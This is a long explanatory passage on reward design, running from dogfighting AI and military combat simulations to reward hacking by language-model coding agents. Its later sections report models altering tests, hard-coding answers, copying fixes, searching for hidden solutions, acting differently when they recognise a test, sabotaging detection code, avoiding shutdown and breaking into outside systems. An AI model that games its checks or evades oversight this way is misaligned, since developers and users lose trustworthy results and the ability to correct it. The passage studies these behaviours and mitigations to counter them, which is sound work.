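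The developers also had to identify missing limits. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the AI consistently beat human pilots in early simulations that had no rule against overloading the airframe. The team added this rule before the live flights.

Valpiani said that the agents committed ["no violations of the training rules"](S16) during the campaign, and Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off in the dogfights. This is good evidence that agents trained for dogfighting can respect limits that the AlphaDogfight agents ignored, but it comes from the programme's own staff and covers few flights. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, also told The Air Current that the team had left the X-62A's automatic safety trips in place. It is unclear how often the trips intervened.

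Officials withheld the win–loss record for security reasons, so outsiders can't tell how many wins the rules prevented. Fortune (2024) reported that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots. The flights also couldn't show whether the head-on gun attack works in the air, because the training rules prohibit it.

### Enforcing limits outside the agent

Engineers can also put a safety limit in a separate program that corrects the agent's commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested such a program on the X-62A in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. The program continually predicts what would happen if it flew a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight. If the manoeuvre would keep the aircraft well within its limits, the pilot's command goes through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the program mixes in more of the backup manoeuvre, and at the limit it takes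 over completely.

The team flew fourteen test scenarios over five flights, with limits on g-force, altitude and where the aircraft could fly. The aircraft stayed within these limits every time, even when the pilot tried to break them. In these flights, the program supervised a human, not an AI agent. An earlier simulation study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), used a related method to supervise a controller trained by reinforcement learning in a model of the X-62A.

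Banger's remark about habits is relevant here, because an agent penalised for close passes throughout its training may avoid them in war too. If a separate program enforces the limit instead, an air force could relax it without retraining the agent. But the program enforces only the limits it has been given, and it depends on accurate predictions. Keeping 500 feet from an enemy is harder than staying above a fixed altitude, because the enemy may manoeuvre unpredictably.

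### The X-62A in 2025 and 2026

DARPA's dogfighting flights continued into 2024, and in May of that year Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A during one. The Test Pilot School has since used the aircraft for broader research. In December 2025 the school announced an upgrade with a new radar and other mission systems (Defense News, 2025). In February 2026 Lockheed Martin reported a successful test of AI that evades missiles.

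Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes two later test programmes, both from April 2026. In one, AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a real aircraft. They made 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School*. This task was more realistic than the one in the AlphaDogfight Trials, where agents received their opponent's exact position. The other programme tested safety rules that prevent an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its users, and it put an outside developer's agent on the aircraft. Kohler does not report how often the rules intervened.

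## Intermediate rewards, from a racing boat to army combat simulations

In ground battles, as in Lockheed's dogfights, an untrained agent rarely succeeds by chance. If it earns reward only for winning, it may fight thousands of battles before it receives any, so designers add intermediate rewards for steps that should lead to victory, such as crossing a river or destroying a tank. The agent may then collect these rewards without ever winning. Researchers encountered this problem in the 1990s, and in 1999 three of them worked out which intermediate rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

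### A bicycle and a boat that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because part of each lap earned reward and the rest brought no penalty. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote their admission that the reward function had rewarded this behaviour.

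The better-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing computer game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

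The two cases look alike but have different causes. Randløv and Alstrøm had a clear goal and added a badly designed reward for approaching it. The boat agent learned from the game's score, and no boat that completed the course normally could have matched the score from circling. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) describe the boat's targets in the same way as the first case, as an intermediate reward that changed the best policy, which is true if the goal was to finish the race.

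OpenAI suggested having the agent imitate human players, asking people to rate its runs, or inferring a sensible goal from many similar games. It did not report testing any of these methods on the boat, and it warned that the third could mislead an agent. For example, someone who learned from racing games that the penalty for leaving the road is small might wrongly assume the same about a real road.

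### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of intermediate reward that avoids the bicycle's problem. The designer gives every state s of the environment a number Φ(s), its potential, which estimates how promising that state is. For the bicycle, this could be the distance to the goal with a minus sign in front. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

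γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which shrinks later rewards. If γ = 1, the extra reward is simply the change in potential. Suppose the agent then travels from A to B to C and back to A:

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the total reward for the loop is zero. The same is true for a loop of any length.

An example from Klassen's slides shows the difference this makes. Four positions lie in a row before a goal. The agent loses 1 point for each step between positions and earns 100 for the final step into the goal, so riding straight there from the far end earns 100 − 3 = 97. A designer who wants faster learning adds 3 points for each forward step between positions. The agent can now step forward and back forever, earning (3 − 1) − 1 = 1 point each time. If the designer instead gives each position a potential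 3 points higher than the last, each backward step also loses the 3 points that the forward step added. The loop then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything, and the direct ride earns 97 + 9 = 106.

Over a whole episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. If the last state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent cannot influence where it starts. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. (In Klassen's example the goal's potential is 9, but subtracting 9 from every potential makes it zero without altering any of the extra rewards.)

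The theorem applies where the next state and the reward depend only on the current state, the action and chance. The potential must depend only on the state, and the designer must use the same γ as the agent. If γ = 1, every policy must also eventually reach an end state that yields no further reward, and that state's potential must be zero. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other added reward may make an inferior policy the best one.

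A wargame with a turn limit can easily break the condition about the end state. If play stops on turn 20 while the potential still measures distance to a city, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) rewards the agent for finishing near the city, even if the agent could never have taken it. The designer has to set the potential to zero when the game ends.

The guarantee covers the best policy but not how quickly an agent finds it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with these extra rewards learns in the same way as one that starts with the potentials as its estimates of future reward. The potential is therefore a first guess that experience can correct. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that its usefulness depends on the agent's other starting estimates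 and on the task's own rewards. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler extra rewards that lack the guarantee and so could in theory change the best policy.

### What potential-based shaping cannot fix

Adding a potential for progress round the course might have led OpenAI's boat to try racing sooner, but by the theorem, circling would still have earned the highest score. To make racing the best policy, OpenAI would have had to change the score itself, for example by awarding points only for finishing.

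The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the simulator is accurate. If tanks can drive through a cliff in the simulation, a policy that sends them through it may remain the best one.

Wargames add another difficulty, because the opponent may be learning too. *MiniHedgemony*, a Stanford University student report by Wang and Soatto, cites earlier work showing that potential-based rewards preserve the equilibria when several agents learn together. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. But the rewards can affect which equilibrium the agents reach, and the new one may be better or worse.

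### A brigade attack in *StarCraft II*

The US Army Research Laboratory built its "artificial commanders" in two simulators. For the first, Goecks and colleagues modified *StarCraft II*, a commercial science-fiction strategy game, to represent a brigade's attack. Siege tanks became armour, and a map of desert terrain included a wadi, a dry riverbed that units could cross in only a few places. The game normally awards points for the value of a player's units and buildings. The team replaced this with four terms:

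- +10 when Blue's force crossed the wadi
- −10 when it retreated back across
- +10 for each Red unit destroyed
- −10 for each Blue unit destroyed

The penalty for retreating closes the loophole in the bicycle example, because crossing and returning adds up to zero. With discounting, a small gain remains, since the penalty comes later than the reward and counts for slightly less. Even with the penalty for losses, Blue can gain by sacrificing a unit. If the unit destroys two enemies before it is destroyed, Blue is still 10 points ahead. The researchers had added this penalty because they were concerned that their agents would sacrifice units whenever this raised the final total, which a human commander might not accept. They found it hard to balance the penalty against the other goals.

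In early experiments, the agent drove armoured units across terrain that was supposed to be impassable. The flaw was in the simulation, so adjusting the four terms would have been the wrong fix. Goecks and colleagues note that such exploits often go unnoticed during training and are discovered only when someone studies the trained agent's behaviour. They suggest deliberately using reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in simulators.

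The trained agent earned slightly more reward than a human player and lost fewer units. The team tested the agent in 100 battles but the human in only 10, so the small difference in reward means little.

The second simulator was OpSim, a planning tool that connects to the Army's command software. The agent gained 0.5 points for damaging an enemy unit and 1 for destroying it, and lost the same amounts when its own units were damaged or destroyed. At every step, it also lost 0.01 points for each kilometre it was from its destination. Compared with a commander program that followed rules written by military experts, the agent cut Blue's average losses from about 4 units to 0.4 and raised Red's from 5.4 to 8.4. It fought only with its armour and fighting infantry and kept vulnerable units out of contact, the opposite of what Frank's cadets did with their support units.

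The reward terms may still have had more influence than the team intended. The agent's best average reward in training was 195, but destroying eight or nine enemy units earns only eight or nine points. If the published terms are complete, nearly all of the reward must have come from damaging units, half a point at a time. The distance penalty, unlike a potential, also takes points from the agent for standing still. An agent that waits 10 kilometres away for 100 steps loses 10 points, the same penalty as for losing ten units. This did no visible harm in an attack, but the same term could teach an agent to rush forward when it should wait in ambush.

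### How the value of a city changed the tactics

Cannon and Goericke, a US Marine captain and a German Army major at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, tested the effect of changing one bonus in a combat simulation. In *Using Convolution Neural Networks to Develop Robust Combat Behaviors Through Reinforcement Learning* (2021), they set two Blue units against one Red unit in a 20-turn game on a hexagonal map. Red never moved, but fired at any Blue unit next to it. Blue earned the bonus for every turn it held the hex containing a city. The officers trained five agents with the bonus at 0, five at 20 and five at 60.

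With no bonus, both Blue units attacked Red together and ignored the city. With a 60-point bonus, they walked past Red, occupied the city on turn 11 and collected 600 points by staying there. With a 20-point bonus, the best plan was to fight first and then send a unit to the city, and three of the five agents learned it. The other two went straight to the city, earned 180 points instead of about 240, and never improved. Cannon and Goericke explain that the training method explores less as it goes on, so these two had settled on the simpler plan without discovering the better one.

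Armies sometimes bypass an enemy to reach an important objective, but in this game bypassing carried no danger once Blue was out of range, because the script kept Red in place. A real enemy could have followed Blue to the city or cut off its supplies.

The training reward also differed from the game's score. Blue scored 1 point for each point of damage it did to Red and lost 2 for each point it suffered. In training, the agent was rewarded only for turns with a positive score, and the reward was that score multiplied by the share of Blue's units still alive. A turn in which Blue only took losses therefore brought no direct penalty.

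The rewards ranked some outcomes in the wrong order. In a battle of two units against two, perfect play could end in two ways, depending on which Blue unit Red shot. One ending had a game score of −50 and earned the agent a reward of 150. The other had a worse score, −100, but earned 175. Red chose its target at random, so the agent could not exploit the difference. In a scenario that let Blue decide which unit to expose, training would have favoured the worse result.

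The discount factor, γ, can also change tactics. Cannon and Goericke describe an earlier study by Boron in which three Blue units faced a strong Red unit and a weaker one. With γ above 0.98, all three attacked the strong unit first. With γ below 0.98, two attacked the strong unit while the third attacked the weak one, which ended the battle sooner. A reward 20 steps away keeps about 67% of its value if γ is 0.98 but only 12% if γ is 0.9, so a lower γ can favor finishing sooner. A programmer who adjusts γ just to make training more stable might therefore switch the agent from massing its forces to dividing them.

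### Objectives and doctrine in a German Army simulation

The German Army and Airbus tried to let a commander choose what an AI agent is rewarded for. *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent trained to command up to ten companies in a battalion-sized battle. An operator gives it an objective in words, such as attacking as quickly as possible or keeping its own losses low, and the reward function changes to match. If there are several objectives, the system weights and adds their rewards.

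The agent also gives its orders in words, using a vocabulary of about two dozen. Early in training, the team kept the objective the same and added "helping rewards", including one for producing meaningful sentences. Later, the team chose objectives at random. The software blocked impossible orders, such as commands to destroyed units.

Möbius and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded only for eliminating enemies may neglect its losses and its mission, but they do not report seeing this happen. They did observe slower learning when the vocabulary contained many unused words and when agents trained on several objectives. Agents trained on three objectives learned more slowly at first than those trained on one, but later achieved a higher win rate.

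In example maps, the same agent moved its companies differently when told to hurry than when told to avoid losses. This is good evidence that the operator's words affected its behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the agent can follow doctrine, which covers much more than speed and losses. The team presents the work as a foundation for agents that will follow doctrine. It suggests changing the simulation itself to handle fixed limits such as no-go areas.

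### Penalties for losses in a game about caution

Wang and Soatto built their game from Hedgemony, a RAND Corporation wargame in which players divide limited defence resources among uncertain future needs. In the 20-turn version, an attacker and a defender choose their moves at the same time. The students compared the game's own scoring, which they call symmetric, with two asymmetric versions, one that penalised bad outcomes more heavily and one that deducted points for actions. They hoped these would produce distinct and more disciplined styles of play.

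Instead, the agents became passive. Games increasingly ran out of time, and in some runs both sides learned to protect their scores by avoiding any decisive contest. Suppose, for example, that an attack has an even chance of gaining 10 points or losing 8. It gains 1 point on average, so a player should attack. If losses count double, the same attack loses 3 points on average, so the player should not attack. Once both sides have learned this, neither attacks and the game runs out of time.

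Wang and Soatto's explanation is that Hedgemony already rewards caution, so the added terms rewarded it a second time. With the game's own scoring, later versions of the agents consistently beat earlier ones. The attacker's Elo rating, a measure of relative playing strength, rose from below 300 to nearly 1,600, and the defender's rose from about 1,000 to nearly 2,000.

The explanation is plausible, but training was fragile even without the added terms. One set of agents improved, collapsed and then partly recovered, until the students limited how far a policy could drift from an earlier version. The students also do not give the size of the penalties, and smaller penalties might have done less harm. The failed runs never became stable enough for the students to compare playing styles as planned.

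### A drone game from 2026

*From Rules to Reasoning*, which Straford, Reliford and Milligan presented at a 2026 symposium, describes a capture-the-flag game between two teams of three drones. An agent earned 5 points per point of damage and 50 for eliminating an opponent, and lost 100 for hitting a teammate. It also earned rewards for surviving each turn and for capturing the flag and bringing it home. Straford and colleagues say this structure encourages agents to complete the mission rather than simply destroy the other team.

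The reward values make that doubtful. Each hit does 25 points of damage and earns 125 points. Four hits destroy a drone, which earns 500 points plus 50 for eliminating it. Shooting down the whole enemy team is therefore worth 1,650 points and also wins the game. The paper does not state the reward for the flag, so it is unclear whether it is large enough to compete. The survival reward also encourages prolonging the game, which could last 200 turns.

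At least the agents cannot collect rewards for damage endlessly, as the boat did with its targets, because drones cannot repair themselves or return. Straford and colleagues report no perverse strategy. They say that agents with a memory of earlier turns captured more flags and survived better than agents following fixed rules, but they give no figures. Counting the agents' wins by flag and by elimination would show which part of the reward they had learned to pursue.

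### Winning and tactical realism

None of these studies measured how realistic the agents' tactics were, for example by asking officers to judge the agents' plans without knowing who made them. The table shows what they measured instead.

| Study | Main measures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Goecks and colleagues, *StarCraft II* | Reward and own losses | A human player and random actions |
| Goecks and colleagues, OpSim | Losses on both sides | Rules written by military experts |
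| Cannon and Goericke | Score, reward and how often play was perfect | Best play worked out by hand |
| Möbius and colleagues | Win rate | Training with one objective |
| Wang and Soatto | Win rate, Elo and games that ran out of time | Earlier versions of the agents |
| Straford and colleagues | Flag captures and survival | Agents with fixed rules |

Cannon and Goericke's standard of perfect play is stricter than a win rate, but they calculated it from the game's own points, so it would not reveal a fault in the scoring. The OpSim comparison used military doctrine only as an opponent to outperform on casualties. Goecks and colleagues leave open how human-like an agent's strategies are, or need to be.

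Wang and Soatto's count of unfinished games was probably the most useful check for perverse strategies. When two passive agents play each other, their win rates can make them look evenly matched, but the timeouts show that neither is trying to win.

### When the AI plays the enemy

Realism matters most if an army uses such an agent as the opponent in a wargame with human players. The agent may be rewarded for winning, but its purpose is to give the players useful practice. An agent that wins by sending tanks over impassable ground would teach officers to guard against an attack that no enemy could make. One that wins on the first morning could end the exercise before most players had done anything. The organisers of Millennium Challenge faced this problem with a human opponent.

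*Scaling Reinforcement Learning Through Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchy* (Rood, 2022), another Naval Postgraduate School thesis, examines how an intelligent opponent can make a wargame fail. Rood proposed putting such opponents through the US Defense Department's formal process for checking that a model works as designed, represents reality well enough and suits its intended use. Rood also tested a hierarchy of agents, in which higher ones direct lower ones, but the hierarchy did not perform well enough for large wargames.

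In *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, a dissertation from the same school, Black (2024) used a learning agent for high-level decisions and scripted agents for smaller tasks. Black reports that this combination improved performance and reliability, although a fuller hierarchy of learning agents showed no gain in early tests. Scripts also give an agent fewer chances to discover strange movements that exploit the simulator, but they can't stop it from choosing a bad objective because it earns more points.

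An agent can also do well in testing and still be too weak an opponent. Cannon and Goericke first trained a Blue agent against the Red unit that never moved, and it learned to win. When they used it as the opponent for a Red agent that could move, Blue acted at random, because it had never seen such positions. Retraining Blue against a Red unit that sometimes moved randomly helped. But one newly trained Red agent learned to meet Blue at the city, where Blue often failed to return fire and usually lost, despite having more units and better cover. A student playing against that Blue agent could learn to win the same way and wrongly conclude that defenders in a city don't return fire.

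## Coding environments that reward passing tests

Language models learn to program partly by reinforcement learning. The usual reward is simpler than those in the combat simulations, since it depends only on whether the model's code passes a set of tests, with no intermediate rewards. Although passing the tests is close to what a user wants, models have found many ways to pass without solving the problem. Experiments from 2025 suggest that learning to do this can also make a model behave worse outside programming.

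### How a passed test becomes the reward

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the standard way to build these environments. A developer takes an open-source project and picks a bug that its programmers have already fixed. The environment contains the project's files from before the fix, a description of the bug, and tests that fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. The model, working as an agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code. The environment then runs the tests, which the agent usually can't see, and turns the result into a reward. No person has to judge the answers, so developers can train models on a very large scale.

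Tests check only a sample of what a program should do. Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, and the tests run it on 7, 8 and 11. A program that just stores those three answers earns the same reward as one that works for every number.

Developers look for tasks that a model solves some of the time, because a task it always passes or always fails teaches it little. But the harder the task, the larger the share of successful attempts that are exploits. Suppose a model tries an exploit in 1 of every 100 attempts, and the exploit works 90% of the time. If honest attempts succeed 10% of the time, about 8% of the successful attempts are exploits. If honest attempts succeed only 1% of the time, nearly half are. Training then increases this share.

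### Altered tests, stored answers and copied solutions

The crudest exploit is to change the tests, or the program that scores them, so that any code passes. An agent can also write code that checks for the tested inputs and returns the expected answers. More elaborate code returns an object that counts as equal to anything, or gives different outputs for the same input depending on how many times a test has called it.

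An agent can also copy the fix from the project's version history if the developer did not remove it. Better tests would not help, because the copied fix is correct. This is a flaw in the simulation, since a programmer facing a new bug has no future fix to look up. Stored answers, by contrast, exploit the scoring rule, and more thorough tests make them harder to use.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that consulting a published solution can be fine in ordinary work but dishonest in a job interview. A training task is more like the interview, because its purpose is to teach the model to fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

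### What researchers found in 2025

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes its tests of OpenAI's o3 model in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one collection of software tasks, o3 reward-hacked in 0.7% of runs. In a second collection, where it could read the whole scoring program, the rate was more than 43 times higher, and on one task o3 eventually reward-hacked in every run. Seeing the scoring program may have prompted o3 to reward-hack, but the tasks in the second collection may also have been harder.

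Unlike the boat-racing agent, which had no concept of a race, o3 seemed to know that it was cheating. After one exploit, METR asked it ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces METR's results for different instructions on one task. The model planned an exploit in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat and 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. METR ran each version only 20 times, too few to read much into the differences, but none of the instructions came close to preventing the exploits. METR knew of only one comparable case among its human testers, who were paid for high scores.

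*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made exploits easier to count by changing the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written description. The researchers told agents to follow the description, so an agent could pass only by violating its instructions. When they changed one expected result per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on large projects but only 2.9% of the short problems.

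These rates don't show how often models cheat when an honest solution exists. Phan and colleagues also object that an agent may take a contradictory test for a mistake, fix it and openly report the change. The criticism is fair, although Zhong and colleagues had told agents not to modify the tests.

### Measurements from 2026

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, looked for deliberate exploits in 3,810 successful runs by recent models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of tasks from real software projects, they confirmed exploits on 24% of the tasks they compared for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 73% for the later Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's rate rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Rates fell in newer models, to 11% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Test conditions, including access to the internet and to version histories,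 differed between models and may explain some of these changes.

The improvement made Fable 5.1's test results look worse. It passed only 36 of the 49 tasks that Fable 5 had passed, so a developer who looked only at passes on these tasks would have preferred Fable 5. But Luo and colleagues had confirmed exploits on 36 of Fable 5's 49 passes and on only 4 of Fable 5.1's 36, so the number of passes without a confirmed exploit rose from 13 to 32.

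Phan and colleagues gave nine agents opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of task, including programming, writing and chess. For the software engineering tasks, they measured the share in which an agent looked for an existing fix.

| Agent | Software engineering (%) | Average of all ten categories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 | 75 |
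| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 46 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15 | 78 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50 | 39 |
| Kimi K3 | 53 | 70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68 | 75 |

GPT-6 Sol never looked for a fix, but it cheated in every run of the creative-writing and knowledge-work tasks. This may be because OpenAI concentrated on the coding exploits it knew about and the model didn't apply the lesson elsewhere. Developers therefore can't take a low rate of cheating in coding as a sign that a model will be honest in other tasks.

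OpenAI's own results need similar caution. OpenAI reports that in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on an unfinished benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. Fable 5.2 also misreported numbers that its code used. In one environment, its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when a sentence in the prompt said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, but it suggests that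 some of the improvement may come from recognising tests. Phan and colleagues had earlier found no such effect in the agents they studied, which cheated as often when they voiced suspicion of being tested as when they did not.

There is less evidence from ordinary use. Rogero cites a study in which the research organisation Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce rated nearly 2% of the sessions as severe cases.

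### What models learn when exploits pay

A model that stores test answers has missed a programming lesson. Two studies from 2025 asked whether it also learns something worse.

For *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues collected more than a thousand examples of an assistant exploiting a scoring rule in short, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. They trained GPT-4.1, a smaller version of it and two Qwen models to imitate the examples. The models then exploited scoring rules in new settings and preferred less knowledgeable graders. GPT-4.1 also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to scoring. For example, it fantasised about setting up a dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down.

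The spread is surprising because the training examples were mild. But the models were copying exploits that the researchers had chosen, whereas in reinforcement learning a model has to find an exploit itself and may practise it alongside much legitimate work. Taylor and colleagues therefore called their evidence preliminary and asked for tests with more realistic training.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published such a test, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model about several exploits, either through specially written documents or in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's training, selected because the exploits worked there. The model learned to use the exploits, and it also began to deceive people, reason about harmful goals and cooperate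 with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.

According to Rogero's summary, further training on human feedback, an ordinary safety method, removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested the model only in conversation might have missed the problem and approved the model.

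The experiment is good evidence that exploits learned in coding can cause wider harm. But it does not show how often normal training has this effect, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the exploits and chose vulnerable environments.

Gui later tested nine models already in use on 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, with the internet blocked and the fix removed from the version history. Nearly every model still looked for the answer. They typically tried to solve the task first, searched the version history when they got stuck, and then searched the version history's internal storage and sometimes the whole disk. METR had seen similar behavior in 2025, when o3 wrote code to read the answers to programming-contest problems, although no answers were there.

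Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer. That is plausible, but a capable agent might also search everywhere because it is stuck. A developer could distinguish these explanations by training one copy of a model in leaky environments and another in sealed ones, then testing both in Gui's environments. Because Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke cheating, the results do not show how common cheating is in everyday programming.

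Models can also search for answers outside the test environment. In July 2026, according to Rogero, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test data, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking. For more than two months beforehand, models in training had exploited one of OpenAI's internal systems, first to exchange messages and later to gain administrative control. When OpenAI discovered this, it fixed the vulnerabilities but continued the training. Rogero argues that the continued training reinforced the models' habit of looking for exploits together.

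### Hidden tests and a way to report a broken task

Hiding the tests prevents an agent from editing them or writing their expected answers into its code. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored performance on ordinary tasks. It reduced cheating most in models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that mainly cheated by editing tests, but agents could still write the expected answers into their code.

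A developer can score an agent's work twice. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes tasks in which the agent can read and sometimes edit its scoring program, while a separate evaluator recalculates the result on data that the agent can't reach. A large gap between the two scores is a warning sign that the agent may have exploited the scoring program. But if the developer uses the second score as the reward, training will reward exploiting that evaluator's weaknesses too, so it is safer to keep at least one check out of the reward.

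Hidden tests don't stop an agent from copying the real solution, and they don't help an agent facing an impossible task. Zhong and colleagues therefore let agents stop and ask for human help. The cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, although Opus 4.1 improved much less. Agents that can admit failure without losing all reward have less reason to cheat, but developers who reward such reports in training need to make sure that models don't start calling every hard task impossible.

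### Penalties and prohibitions

A developer can also use a second model as a monitor and subtract reward when it finds an exploit. METR warned in 2025 that this could teach a model to cheat more subtly. Suppose an attempt that passes the tests earns 1 point, but loses 1 point instead if the monitor detects an exploit. If the monitor catches 90% of obvious exploits, one that always passes the tests earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average. If it catches only 10% of subtle exploits, one that always passes earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An honest attempt earns 0.1 on a task where honest attempts succeed 10% of the time. The penalty makes obvious cheating score worse than an honest attempt, but subtle cheating still scores highest.

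Rogero reports that penalising particular patterns reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it, and that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions. METR preferred to find exploits with a monitor and then fix the scoring program.

Prohibitions have similar limits. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), researchers trained four small models on coding tasks with prompts that ranged from requesting exploits to forbidding them. Forbidding exploits delayed and reduced them, but all four models still learned them and often disguised them in their reasoning. One model could still identify the exploits as cheating, but described using them as a way to prevent cheating.

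Instructions not to cheat work somewhat better on finished models than they did on o3. Phan and colleagues found that adding "Don't cheat!" to a prompt could reduce cheating substantially, though not reliably. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model exploited impossible coding problems 37.5% of the time, and 20% of the time when the prompt told it not to. The rates for the older Opus 4.6 were 45% and 37.5%. Some cheating persisted in the simple puzzle games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) even when the prompt forbade it.

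### Auditing environments before training

Developers can look for exploits before a model trains on them. Luo and colleagues describe an earlier audit of 1,968 tasks, in which an attacking agent given only the task description could exploit 16%. A second agent repaired the scoring programs, and a third confirmed that honest solutions still passed. On one benchmark, the attacker's success rate fell from 62% to 0%. This extends the test strategies that Price and colleagues recommended for hacking contests by replacing the imagined attacker with an agent that searches for exploits.

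The result depends on how good the attacker is, since a later model may find an exploit that an earlier one missed. Repairs can also fail. In case studies by Luo and colleagues, blocking the route that an agent had used did not always protect the solution, because the agent could reach the same information another way. The researchers therefore replayed the old exploit, ran new attempts on the repaired task and examined every new pass. No attempt on the final versions reached the protected information, and they judged every pass legitimate. But they completed this process for only three cases, and language models did most of the judging.

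A developer also has to confirm that the repaired task still has an honest solution. Otherwise the repair may leave a task that the next model can pass only by cheating. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage bad behaviour, and that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

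When an audit misses an exploit, a developer can still try to limit what the model learns from it. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, then leaves that instruction out when people use the model. One prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) says that the training run is partly a search for weak environments and asks the model to help the developers by exploiting them.

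MacDiarmid and colleagues found that permission of this kind reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, although the model still exploited the tests more than 99% of the time. The likely reason is that a model with permission is following instructions when it exploits the tests, whereas a model that does so against its developers' wishes may learn to be the kind of assistant that deceives people.

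*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggests a second, simpler explanation. The model may learn to exploit tests only when it sees the special instruction, which does not appear in normal use. An experiment in *Countdown-Code* (2026) fits this explanation. Two small Qwen models exploited arithmetic tasks nearly 100% of the time with the instruction and almost never without it.

The difference matters because a habit tied to a prompt can return when the model sees a similar prompt. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reviews later studies in which statements resembling an inoculation prompt brought back misbehaviour, even when they meant the opposite. Riché and Warncke attributed part of the benefit of inoculation to training with any fixed prompt, whatever it says, and Wong and colleagues found only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. *Shallow Beliefs*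 found that training on synthetic documents did not inoculate a model against the wider misbehaviour.

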